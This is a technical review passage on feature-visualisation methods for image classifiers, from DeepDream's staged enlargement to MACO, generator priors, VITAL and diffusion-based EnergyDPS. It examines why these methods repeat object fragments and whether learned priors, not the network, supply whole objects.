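Staged enlargement comes from DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced in *Inceptionism* (2015). DeepDream runs gradient ascent on a small version of an image, enlarges the result and repeats until the image reaches full size. Audun Øygard soon adapted Google's code to draw single ImageNet classes with GoogLeNet. His repository page, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, credits changes by Kyle McDonald. Mike Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) lists Øygard and McDonald among the first to use blur as a regulariser for class images.

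Øygard's script for drawing two classes in one picture, *deepdraw mixing classes*, has four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Image width | Width of the blur, in pixels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 350 pixels | 2.5, falling to 0.78 | Final |
| 2 | 150 | 420 pixels | 0.94, falling to 0.78 | Final |
| 3 | 150 | 504 pixels | 0.94, falling to 0.44 | Second auxiliary |
| 4 | 10 | 504 pixels | 0.44, falling to 0.30 | First auxiliary |

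GoogLeNet has two auxiliary classifiers, attached to earlier layers to help with training, and each produces its own scores for the 1,000 classes. They depend on fewer layers than the final classifier, so they probably contribute finer detail. This would suit the late stages, when the script applies little blur.

The early blur makes it harder for the search to start many small fragments at once, because it keeps wiping out small patches of feathers while a broad shape can survive. Enlarging the image then makes that shape fill more of the network's input, since GoogLeNet always receives a crop 224 pixels wide. A bird that is 150 pixels wide in the first stage is 216 pixels wide by the third, which leaves little room in the crop for a second bird.

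The script also crops close to a point the researcher chooses. In the first stage, the crop's position typically varies by only about three pixels, so the search changes little more than 41% of the frame for each class.

In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard moved the point along a path. He got a line of jellyfish and, with another class, a circle of juncos (small birds). He had not changed the network, so the number of animals depended on where he ran the search.

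In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard visualised units in the middle layers of GoogLeNet by maximising each unit at a single position. The centre of each image usually represented the unit well, but random details filled the edges, so the image as a whole was not coherent. Images from VGG-S, which has only five convolutional layers, were easier to read.

Øygard suggested that the deeper network causes more trouble because each layer discards details such as pose and lighting. A search that works backwards has to fill in these details, and those filled in for one layer may not fit those filled in for another. He called the result "structural noise" and offered this explanation only as a hypothesis. The details are not literally filled in layer by layer, because the gradient passes through all the layers together, but the search can still fill in arbitrarily any detail the network ignores.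 The disorder at the edges may also have a simpler cause, since pixels there affect the unit only weakly but still drift, as Yosinski and colleagues had noticed.

### Keeping one blurry object in the centre

Nguyen and colleagues designed centre-biased regularisation to reduce repeated fragments. The method starts with very heavy smoothing, which tends to leave a single blurry object, then sharpens that object while leaving little chance for others to form.

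Each iteration first changes the image to raise the class score. It then replaces the result with a smoother image that has less total variation. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how close the smoothed image must stay to the unsmoothed one, so a small $\lambda$ means heavy smoothing. The first three phases run for 150 iterations each:

| Phase | Canvas width | $\lambda$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
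| 1 | 227 pixels | 0.001 | 11 |
| 2 | 272 pixels | 0.08 | 6 |
| 3 | 327 pixels | 2 | 1 |

At the start of each new phase, the method enlarges the image by 20%. CaffeNet still receives a region 227 pixels wide, and the centre of that region must lie within a small square in the middle of the image. The learning rate falls so that the search keeps refining the first object and can't easily grow a new one.

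In the last two phases, the method crops the gradient to its central 127 × 127 pixels. Phase 4 runs for 30 iterations on only the centre of the image, which sharpens the object. Phase 5 runs for 10 iterations with the input region placed anywhere on the canvas, to even out the sharpness between the centre and the edges.

Ordinary jitter also favours the centre slightly. On a 272-pixel canvas, every 227-pixel crop includes the central 182-pixel square, while a corner pixel appears in only one crop. But that square covers 45% of the canvas, enough room for several ostrich heads. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found that jitter alone did not reduce repetition.

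Their centre-biased images, such as the single milk can mentioned earlier, contain far fewer duplicated fragments. They caution that the method only biases the search towards drawing near the centre and does not guarantee a single object. It did not substantially improve searches that started from averaged photographs, perhaps because the averages already had a centred layout.

They also tested jitter with a blur that shrank during the run, but without the bias towards the centre. The images were about as good as those made with total variation and jitter and still contained repeated fragments, so starting blurry is not enough by itself. The full method also restricts the position of the crops, enlarges the canvas and lowers the learning rate, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

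None of these fixes alters the class score. In the 7 by 7 pepper example, a frame full of peppers would still score higher than one pepper on a blank background, but the search would have fewer chances to fill the edges. The single milk can is evidence that CaffeNet can guide the search to a recognisable can, but not that the network scores one can higher than several.

*Plug-In Inversion*, by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), uses centring and zooming. Centring starts with a small patch in the middle and adds borders around it as the search proceeds, so the middle develops first. Zooming starts with a small version of the image and enlarges it, which settles the large shapes first. However, once a border has been added, the search can still improve its score by drawing another copy of the same part there.

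### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues changed the variables that the search adjusts. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves of brightness. For an image $L$ pixels wide and $L$ pixels high, the value at position $p$ is

$$x(p) = \frac{1}{L^2} \sum_k r_k\, e^{i\varphi_k}\, e^{2\pi i\, k \cdot p / L}$$

where $k$ gives the number of cycles across and down the frame, the magnitude $r_k$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase $\varphi_k$ sets where its peaks fall. In photographs, the magnitudes fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency.

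The method in *Feature Visualization* writes each coefficient $r_k e^{i\varphi_k}$ as $w_k z_k$ and runs gradient ascent on $z_k$. The fixed weights $w_k$ are larger for low frequencies, in line with the magnitudes in photographs. The gradient with respect to $z_k$ contains one factor of $w_k$, and converting the change back to the image adds another:

$$\Delta(w_k z_k) \propto w_k^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial (w_k z_k)}$$

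Compared with a search over pixels, a wave with 2 cycles across the frame gains a factor of 256 in speed over a wave with 32 cycles. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which takes steps of similar size whether a gradient is large or small, so in practice the factor is closer to 16. They also measured how colours vary together in the training photographs and adjusted the variables so the search could change colours more independently.

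Their searches ran for 2,560 steps. Before each step, they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

These fixes all target high-frequency noise. Like jitter, the other random transformations move the whole image together, so they don't reduce the number of ostrich heads in the frame. The Fourier variables don't remove the incentive to repeat either, because they can describe the same images as pixels and each image keeps the same score. They change only the path of the search, and so which local maximum it reaches. Updating low frequencies faster could help a large shape form early, but each wave extends across the whole frame, so nothing confines that shape to one place.

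Olah and colleagues thought the resulting images looked a lot better and developed faster, though they said fair comparisons are difficult. They could not tell whether the Fourier variables only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser.

The method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to synthesise ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). On average, these images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not see this with VGG or the much older LeNet.

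### Fixing the magnitudes and searching over phases

To remove the excess high frequencies, Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes and let the search change only the phases. They call the method MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. Each $r_k$ is the average magnitude at that frequency over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and the search adjusts the phases $\varphi$ to find

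$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a\left( \tau\left( \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}) \right) \right) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. MACO uses only two transformations, adding noise and enlarging a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. A search takes 256 steps. Fel and colleagues searched over phases because earlier experiments found that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

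The crops may matter as much as the magnitudes. Fel and colleagues removed the components one after another on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and measured plausibility and FID. Plausibility is the distance between a synthesised image and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the whole set of synthesised images with photographs, using another network's features. Lower scores are better on both.

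| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| No transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| No mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| No mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method, with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method, without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without transformations, MACO has a slightly worse FID than the Fourier method and a slightly better plausibility distance. Fixing the magnitudes alone therefore makes little difference by these measures, and much of MACO's advantage depends on combining fixed magnitudes with crops and noise.

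The crops could even encourage repetition. The search maximises the average score over many crops, so if they fall all over the frame, an image with a copy in every region will score higher than an image with one object in the middle. Crops that fall mostly near the centre could instead discourage repetition.

### Why a natural spectrum allows many copies

Fel and colleagues say that fixing the magnitudes keeps the image in "the space of natural images", but magnitudes contain very little information about how many objects an image shows.

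Suppose a pattern on a blank background has the Fourier transform $O(k)$. Moving the pattern by $d$, and letting it wrap around at the edges, changes the transform to

$$O(k)\, e^{-2\pi i\, k \cdot d / L}$$

The extra factor has a magnitude of 1, so the move changes only the phases. With $n$ copies at positions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the squared magnitude is

$$|X(k)|^2 = |O(k)|^2 \left( n + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos \frac{2\pi\, k \cdot (d_i - d_j)}{L} \right)$$

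If the copies are scattered irregularly, the cosines are positive about as often as they are negative, so the bracket averages about $n$ over the frequencies. Drawing each copy at $1/\sqrt{n}$ of full contrast cancels this factor. Four ostrich heads at half contrast therefore have roughly the same spectrum as one head at full contrast. The average brightness of the image still differs, but a lighter or darker background can correct it.

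The match is only rough, since the bracket can be far from $n$ at any one frequency. But a photograph of a single ostrich doesn't match the average spectrum of ImageNet exactly either. In both cases, the search has to adjust details to fit the fixed magnitudes, and the constraint doesn't favour one ostrich over several.

MACO rules out exact tiling but allows scattered copies. If an image repeats the same tile exactly in a 4 by 4 grid, the copies cancel at every frequency except those where both components of $k$ are multiples of 4, so only one frequency in 16 can have any energy. MACO requires the average magnitude at every frequency, which a tiled image cannot have.

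Fixed magnitudes also leave an incentive to add copies. By the earlier arithmetic for an averaged class score, a copy drawn at a fraction $s$ of full contrast adds $s\Delta/N$. With $n$ copies at a contrast of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total is

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{\Delta}{N} = \sqrt{n}\, \frac{\Delta}{N}$$

Four faint copies add twice as much as one strong copy if activations grow in proportion to contrast, which is at best approximately true in modern networks with normalisation layers.

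Fel and colleagues recognise that synthesised images often contain repeated patterns or unimportant elements. They average the gradients over the search to make a transparency mask, which fades the areas where the gradients were weak. The mask can hide a meaningless background, but it doesn't change the search. If several copies contribute equally to the score, their gradients will be similar, so the mask won't keep one and hide the others.

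MACO beat the Fourier method on every automatic measure in the main comparison, but none of them measures how many objects an image contains or whether they are complete. The researchers calculated FID from only the central 299 × 299 pixels of each 512 × 512 image, or 34% of the area, so copies near the edges had no effect. They also tested whether six other classifiers recognised the images. VGG-16 correctly classified 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% of the Fourier images. However, VGG-16 can also classify most texturised photographs correctly, so its success doesn't require whole objects.

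A separate study of 174 people tested whether the images helped them predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and chose the one that would activate the unit more. They chose better with MACO images than with Fourier images, which were not significantly better than no images. This is good evidence that MACO images are useful. But the task is to work out which part of a photograph matters, and a clear picture of an isolated part could help with that as much as a picture of a whole object.

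### Building the image from coarse and fine layers

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also changed the variables, but they used blocks of pixels instead of waves. Their method adds up images at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, after enlarging each to full size:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\left( \sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components $P_r$ at once.

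The coarse components speed up changes that cover a large area. In a 7 × 7 component, each cell covers 32 × 32 (1,024) pixels of the final image. With simple enlargement, the gradient for the cell is the sum of the gradients at those pixels. If the pixel gradients are all the same, the sum is 1,024 times as large as one of them. If they are the same size but have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically only about 32 times as large. The cell therefore responds much more strongly to gradients that agree across its area than to noise.

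Like the Fourier variables, this changes the path of the search but rules out no image, because the 224 × 224 component alone could produce any picture. Fort and Whitaker show that the power spectrum of a generated image resembles that of photographs. By the argument above, this is evidence that the image is free of excess noise, but not that it is free of repeated objects.

The search runs for 100 steps. At each step it applies 32 random shifts, of up to 56 pixels in each direction, and adds pixel noise. The canvas is 336 pixels wide. Every shifted crop includes the central 112 pixels, while the outer parts appear less often, so the method has a mild bias towards the centre. At the end, it keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels, discarding the outer 56% of the canvas.

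Instead of a class score, the method maximises how well the image matches a text description according to CLIP, a family of networks trained on images with captions. CLIP converts the image and the text into vectors of 512 numbers, $f(I)$ and $u$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(f(I), u) = \frac{f(I) \cdot u}{|f(I)|\,|u|}$$

Cosine similarity doesn't reward repetition as directly as an averaged class score does. If a second copy of the object only made $f(I)$ longer, the score would stay the same, because the formula divides by that length. A second copy could still raise the score by outweighing the background, or lower it if CLIP had learned from captions to distinguish one dog from several.

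Repetition was still enough of a problem for Fort and Whitaker to add a text prompt against it. They gave the phrase "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 to prevent what they call image stacking. For pictures of national flags, they also added "cohesive single subject" with a weight of 0.6. These prompts combine into a single target, since

$$\sum_i w_i \cos(f(I), u_i) = \frac{f(I)}{|f(I)|} \cdot \sum_i w_i \frac{u_i}{|u_i|}$$

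The negative prompt moves the target away from CLIP's representation of stacked photographs. It acts on the arrangement of the whole image, which the shifts, the noise and the coarse components do not control. It works only if the network has learned about such images. ImageNet has no class for multiple exposures, so someone visualising CaffeNet's bell pepper unit can't subtract one.

Another negative prompt, "Optical Character Recognition", keeps the requested words from appearing as text in the picture. Written words are an extreme case of a local pattern that scores highly without the object, here in a network trained on captions.

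The evidence that the method produces coherent images is mainly pictures. Fort and Whitaker show 18 images for different prompts and four runs each for an Icelandic eruption and for Cambridge on a winter night. The repeated runs look consistent, but a landscape or a skyline is an easy test because it can contain any number of peaks or towers. A lighthouse or an ostrich would show more clearly whether the search produced one complete object.

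Their ablation test adds the components step by step and consists of three pictures. Searching over pixels alone gives noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and an ensemble of three CLIP networks gives some structure, and adding the coarse components makes the image coherent. The researchers say that the ensemble helps only slightly and that one network is enough, although some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason. The three pictures don't isolate the effect of the "multiple exposure" prompt.

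Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from their 512-number vectors and recovered much of the original layout, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained scattered birds from deep layers of older classifiers. The two experiments used different networks as well as different searches. The network may explain part of the improvement, since other networks trained on images and text had some of the highest scores on the test of configural sensitivity. Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models", which goes well beyond their experiments, since these mostly used CLIP. Running the same search on CaffeNet or VGG-16 would show how much of the coherence comes from the coarse components.

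### Recipes in current use

*Probing the Probes* and *SALVE*, both from 2025, still use the older regularisers, which do not limit the number of objects. Staged enlargement is still taught as of 2026 in *Deep Dream*, a tutorial for the software library Keras that runs gradient ascent on a small image and enlarges it step by step. But the tutorial starts from an existing picture, so it doesn't have to assemble an object from noise.

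## Fixes that draw on real images, and where the whole object then comes from

Other fixes add information from photographs to the search, through a trained image generator, a set of statistics or a starting picture. The results are much more coherent, but a prior that already encodes what a whole pepper looks like can produce one whether or not the network being visualised responds to whole peppers.

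Bayes' rule, which Yosinski and colleagues used to argue for stronger priors, also shows the risk of using them. Let $x_1$ be an image of a whole pepper and $x_2$ a frame of scattered pepper skin. Given the label $y$, "bell pepper", their relative probability is

$$\frac{p(x_1 \mid y)}{p(x_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x_1)}{p(y \mid x_2)} \times \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

If the classifier gives both images the same probability, the first factor on the right is 1 and the result depends only on the prior. A good model of photographs gives the whole pepper a far higher probability than the fragments, so a whole pepper will appear even if the network's output doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. A whole pepper can appear even if the network gives the fragments a slightly higher probability.

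### Searching over a generator's code

Instead of changing pixels, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the input to an image generator. Their method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximisation), looks for

$$v^* = \arg\max_v \bigl( a(G(v)) - \lambda \lVert v \rVert \bigr)$$

where $v$ is a code of 4,096 numbers, $G$ is the generator that turns the code into an image, and $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The penalty on large codes is small, with $\lambda = 0.005$.

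The generator learned about layout from ImageNet photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to rebuild each photograph from its activations in fc6, the first of CaffeNet's three fully connected layers. Training rewarded the generator for matching the photograph's pixels and its features in CaffeNet, and for fooling a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The search also caps each number in the code according to the range of values that the validation photographs produce.

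Changing one number in the code can alter pixels across the frame at once, so the search can adjust a whole object in a single step. The generator also can't produce most possible images, whereas the Fourier variables in the previous section could describe any image.

The pictures often show one centred object, such as a table lamp. Some classes, including "beacon", often appear in a standard view, although earlier searches for "beacon" on the same type of network filled the frame with lighthouses. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network captures a great deal of global structure "even at the last output layer", which contradicts their 2014 view.

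Another experiment in the same paper weakens that conclusion. The researchers compared four generators, each of which rebuilds photographs from a different layer of CaffeNet. Codes from the two convolutional layers typically gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from the two fully connected layers gave much more coherent images. All four generators had learned from photographs and the target network was the same, so the main difference was how the image was encoded.

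Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each number in a convolutional code describes a small region, whereas a fully connected code describes the whole image at once. The search has to set the convolutional numbers separately, and none of them records whether the picture shows one robin or four. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes may contain too many numbers to optimise well. On either explanation, optimising the class score was not enough to produce a whole robin.

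An fc6 code from CaffeNet may fit both a whole bird and a scattered one. Mahendran and Vedaldi, using weaker priors, had turned activations from the fully connected layers of similar networks into several scattered birds. If the code does fit both, a generator trained on photographs will draw the whole one, so its output doesn't prove that CaffeNet recorded the layout.

### Tests of what the generator imposes

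Nguyen and colleagues tested for this problem by training three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of them. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined the quarters in random order. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then ran DGN-AM on all three networks with the same generator as before.

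The images for the altered classes had the same alterations as the training photographs, including cut-up objects, while those for the ordinary classes were often coherent. The generator can evidently draw a disordered object when doing so raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the global structure does not come "exclusively" from the prior.

However, the network in the cut-up test had to distinguish intact photographs of ostriches from cut-up ones. Its training therefore rewarded it for using the arrangement of the quarters, or at least the straight seams between them. Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't reward using either. The experiment compares a score that favours whole objects with one that favours cut-up objects, but the bell pepper question concerns a score that may hardly distinguish the two. A network trained only on cut-up photographs would be a better test. If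 the generator drew whole objects for that network, their arrangement could not have come from the network's training images.

In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues investigated why some DGN-AM images still lacked global structure. For many dog classes, the method produced blobs of fur instead of an animal on four legs. The researchers took five classes with this problem (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest), moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into separate classes, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Images synthesised for the new classes showed whole school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing up.

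The same generator drew a whole terrier for one unit and fur for another, so it does not turn every class into a complete object. The researchers attribute the fur to the variety of the training photographs. Standard views make up only 2% of the photographs for "school bus" and 4% for "Irish terrier", compared with 39% for "beacon" and 49% for "brambling", a small bird. This proportion can't fully explain the results, because it is 18% for "cup", which came out badly, and 19% for "joystick", which came out well.

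Here too the new classes changed what training rewards, since the network had to separate standing terriers from other pictures of terriers. The new school bus class started from only about 26 photographs, which the researchers expanded to roughly 1,300 altered copies, so the network may have learned the layout of those few pictures in unusual detail.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the same generator to weaker networks. They trained one network on only 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%, until each classified all its training photographs correctly. These networks reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the well-trained one, and gave worse but still recognisable images. The researchers also followed a network through its training, and its images started out blurry and became clearer. Image quality therefore depends partly on the network. However, the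 published comparison covers only how clear and recognisable the images were, not whether their objects were complete.

There is also evidence against treating the coherent images as the ones that activate a unit most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. They chose the search settings by the quality of the images.

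### A stronger prior on the code

DGN-AM tends to draw the same composition again and again, such as a close-up of a single cardoon plant on a green background. To get more variety, the Plug & Play networks add a learned prior on the code itself:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \epsilon_1 \bigl( R(v_t) - v_t \bigr) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log P_c(G(v_t))}{\partial v_t} + \text{noise}$$

In the version that worked best, $R$ turns the code into an image with the generator and runs that image through CaffeNet to get a new fc6 code. The first correction moves the code towards codes that change little in this round trip, and the second raises the log-probability of the class. The researchers set $\epsilon_1$ to 0.00001 and $\epsilon_2$ to 1. A large $\epsilon_1$ made the images generic instead of specific to the class.

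Although $\epsilon_1$ is small, the prior still has considerable influence because every image comes from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues found that the round trip tolerates a lot of noise in the code. They regard this as an advantage, since the generator could turn an unrealistic code back into a realistic picture. But it is a drawback for anyone trying to find out what the classifier has learned. If the search finds a code that scores well because it describes scattered parts, the generator may combine them into an object.

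The same researchers used the method to fill in missing regions of photographs. They took its success as a sign that the models "understand" concepts such as the bell pepper. But those models are the classifier and the generator together, and a generator trained on photographs of peppers could complete a pepper with little help from the classifier.

A generator can also fail to show something that a network has learned. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the method failed to draw good giraffes or people, which are not categories in the generator's training set. A poor picture of a giraffe therefore isn't evidence that the captioning network has learned only parts of a giraffe. But the generator drew convincing alleys and hotel rooms for a network trained on scenes, although the generator's training set had no such categories either.

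### Matching averages

Other methods use statistics from real images. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced DeepInversion to recover training images from a trained network. The method raises the class score while keeping the mean and variance of each internal feature close to the values recorded during training. Many networks store these values in their batch normalisation layers, so DeepInversion doesn't need the original photographs.

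Matching both values can limit the number of copies, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a feature responds with strength $s$ at $n$ of $N$ positions and is zero elsewhere. Its mean and mean square are

$$m = \frac{ns}{N}, \qquad q = \frac{ns^2}{N}$$

Fixing only the mean, $m$, would allow four faint heads instead of one strong one. Fixing the variance too also fixes the mean square, $q$. Together, $m$ and $q$ determine the strength, $s = q/m$, and the number of active positions, $n = Nm^2/q$, where $N$ is the total number of positions.

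But DeepInversion takes its averages over a batch of images, so one image could have too many heads if others had too few. The stored values also describe ImageNet as a whole, not ostriches in particular. An image synthesised alone has to match averages that no single photograph needs to match, which may be why the results depend heavily on batch size. In a later comparison on ResNet-50, a separate classifier recognised 29.90% of the images made in batches of 64 but only 4.73% of those made one at a time.

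### Matching the whole distribution

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replace the mean and variance with the full distribution of each feature's activations, taken from photographs of the class in question. For a class unit, the method works as follows:

1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class and run them through the network.
2. For each feature in the chosen layers, list its activations at all positions in each photograph and sort each list from highest to lowest.
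3. Average the sorted lists, so that the first value is the average highest activation, the second is the average second-highest, and so on.
4. Run the synthesised image through the network and sort its activations in the same way.
5. Change the pixels to bring the two lists closer together, and repeat.

For one feature, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( z_{(i)} - r_{(i)} \bigr)^2$$

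where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest activation in the synthesised image and $r_{(i)}$ is the corresponding average for the photographs. Sorting only changes the order of the activations, so the gradient can pass through it to the pixels. The method does not maximise the class score at all, although ResNet-50 gives the intended label to 99.90% of the finished images.

This loss removes the incentive to add copies. Suppose a feature for ostrich heads has a 7 by 7 grid of activations, and in the photographs three cells are 10 and the other 46 are zero. An image with one head of the same size has a loss of zero. An image with four heads has 12 active cells, nine more than the photographs, so its loss is $9 \times 100 / 49$, about 18.4. An averaged class score would have increased as much for the fourth head as for the first.

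The loss also makes the copies compete, because each cell's target depends on its rank. The target is 10 for the three strongest cells and zero for all the others, so a head that becomes strong early suppresses the rest.

Averaging the lists blurs this effect for classes whose photographs differ. If half the bell pepper photographs have three active cells and the other half have 15, the averaged list contains three values of 10 followed by 12 values of 5. The ideal image then has one pepper's worth of full-strength activity with 12 half-strength cells around it, which matches neither kind of photograph.

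### Why the right number of parts can still be in the wrong places

Sorting discards position. The three active head cells can be anywhere in the grid, even far apart, without changing the loss. VITAL also sorts each feature separately, so neither the loss for heads nor the loss for necks depends on whether a head is on a neck. The texture description of Gatys and colleagues retains more of this information, because it records which filters respond at the same places.

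Layout can affect the loss only through features with wide receptive fields. If some feature in the last block responds to a complete ostrich, the synthesised image must activate it about as strongly as the photographs do, and separate parts won't be enough. The layout of a VITAL image therefore depends on the network having such features, which makes the method more informative than a generator that produces whole birds regardless of what the network detects.

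An ablation on ResNet-50 is consistent with this. Matching only the early blocks produced colours and textures, while matching deeper ones added the object's shape and structure, along with more high-frequency noise. Görgün and colleagues use all five blocks for their final images.

They also admit that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners for ResNet-50. They attribute the errors in images of a Persian cat and a husky to the distribution-matching loss, which they say loses local details and produces unrealistic structure. One would expect such errors from a loss that counts features without recording where they are.

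### A whole mushroom, or only its cap

VITAL also uses relevance weighting and a transparency map like MACO's. The researchers developed relevance weighting mainly for units inside the network. A unit for birds' beaks, for example, may often be active in photographs that also contain grass, and plain matching would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. VITAL computes this score using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a unit and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

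Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance weighting on class units. For the mushroom class "agaric", plain matching produced an image of the mushroom with its stem, while relevance weighting produced an image that showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spore print. The researchers describe a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning, and they use plain matching for class units in their main results.

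If the relevance scores are accurate, the class score for "agaric" depends mostly on the cap, and the complete mushroom appears because the reference photographs contain stems. This is one example, and methods for assigning relevance are open to dispute, but it is the clearest sign in the VITAL experiments that a whole object can come from the reference images when the class score depends on only part of it.

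Another way to measure the influence of the reference photographs is to change them while keeping the network the same. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class, a separate classifier recognised 47.30% of the resulting images, down from 66.62%. ResNet-50, the network being visualised, still gave the intended label to 99.93%.

### How researchers measure the improvement

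For the main comparison, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP as the separate classifier. They described each ImageNet class with 80 short phrases, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP's first choice was the right class. The photographs are ones that the visualised network had classified correctly. The comparison has no DeepInversion results for the last three networks.

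| Network | Fourier method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.73 | 12.87 | 29.90 | 66.62 | 69.11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.87 | 9.33 | 10.00 | 58.70 | 70.64 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 2.77 | 7.20 | – | 63.53 | 65.66 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.67 | 3.93 | – | 68.17 | 64.78 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.30 | 17.53 | – | 55.97 | 65.83 |

VITAL scores far higher than the other methods on every network. On ViT-L-16, CLIP classified VITAL's images correctly more often than real photographs. No synthesised image can be more natural than a photograph, so the test must measure something other than naturalness, probably how strongly an image displays the features of its class.

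CLIP can also recognise objects whose parts are out of place, as it did with Burgert and colleagues' shuffled photographs, so a scrambled object can still get a high score in the table.

The figures for the older methods may depend on the settings. In this comparison, ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 29.43% of the MACO images made for it, whereas VGG-16 recognised most of the MACO images in Fel and colleagues' own tests.

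VITAL also did better in a study with 58 participants. They rated how well images matched a class name and how well images for inner units matched photographs, then described images in their own words. VITAL received far more of the top two ratings than the other methods, and a text-comparison program scored the descriptions of its images as closer to the true class name. The descriptions are the best evidence of the three because participants wrote them without knowing the answer. But they don't show whether an image contained a whole object, since a person could write "ostrich" after seeing either one complete bird or six separate heads.

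FID has a similar limitation. It also favours VITAL, because VITAL matches the kind of internal features that FID compares. The researchers acknowledge this overlap.

None of these measures shows how many objects an image contains or whether they are complete. A simple, direct test would be to have raters count the complete objects and loose parts in each image, without knowing which method made it, and do the same for photographs of the class.

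### Diffusion models as the prior

The newest methods use diffusion models, the kind of generator that Doshi and colleagues used to make their anagrams. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a general principle. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of the feature under study. They look for a new distribution $q$ whose images have an average activation of at least some target, and which otherwise differs as little as possible from $p$. They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

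$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a higher target requires a larger $\beta$. Unlike a search for the single best image, this describes a whole population of images, and strongly activating ones become more common in it without excluding the rest.

Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this distribution with a diffusion model. At each step, the model predicts the finished picture from the current noisy one. EnergyDPS then calculates how to change the noisy picture so that the prediction activates the feature more strongly, and adds a small amount of that change to the usual denoising step.

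Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a network trained without labels. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that strongly activate the feature. In a blinded study of 100 features, four people and two language models saw four images per method and rated how clearly the images shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. EnergyDPS also scored highest on two automatic measures of image quality, though its lead over DiffExplainer on one of them was negligible (6.78 to 6.75).

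The researchers argue that their principle removes several sources of outside bias. It needs no handmade regulariser, which would add its own preferences to the picture, and no text prompt, which can express only what words can describe. These are real advantages. But the principle defines a good explanation partly by its closeness to natural images, so it makes the picture depend more on the diffusion model. For two images, the formula gives

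$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\, e^{\beta (s(x_1) - s(x_2))}$$

If the diffusion model makes a whole pepper a million times as probable as scattered skin, and the two activate the feature equally, the method will almost always draw the whole pepper. The scattered skin would need an activation higher by $13.8/\beta$ to be drawn equally often.

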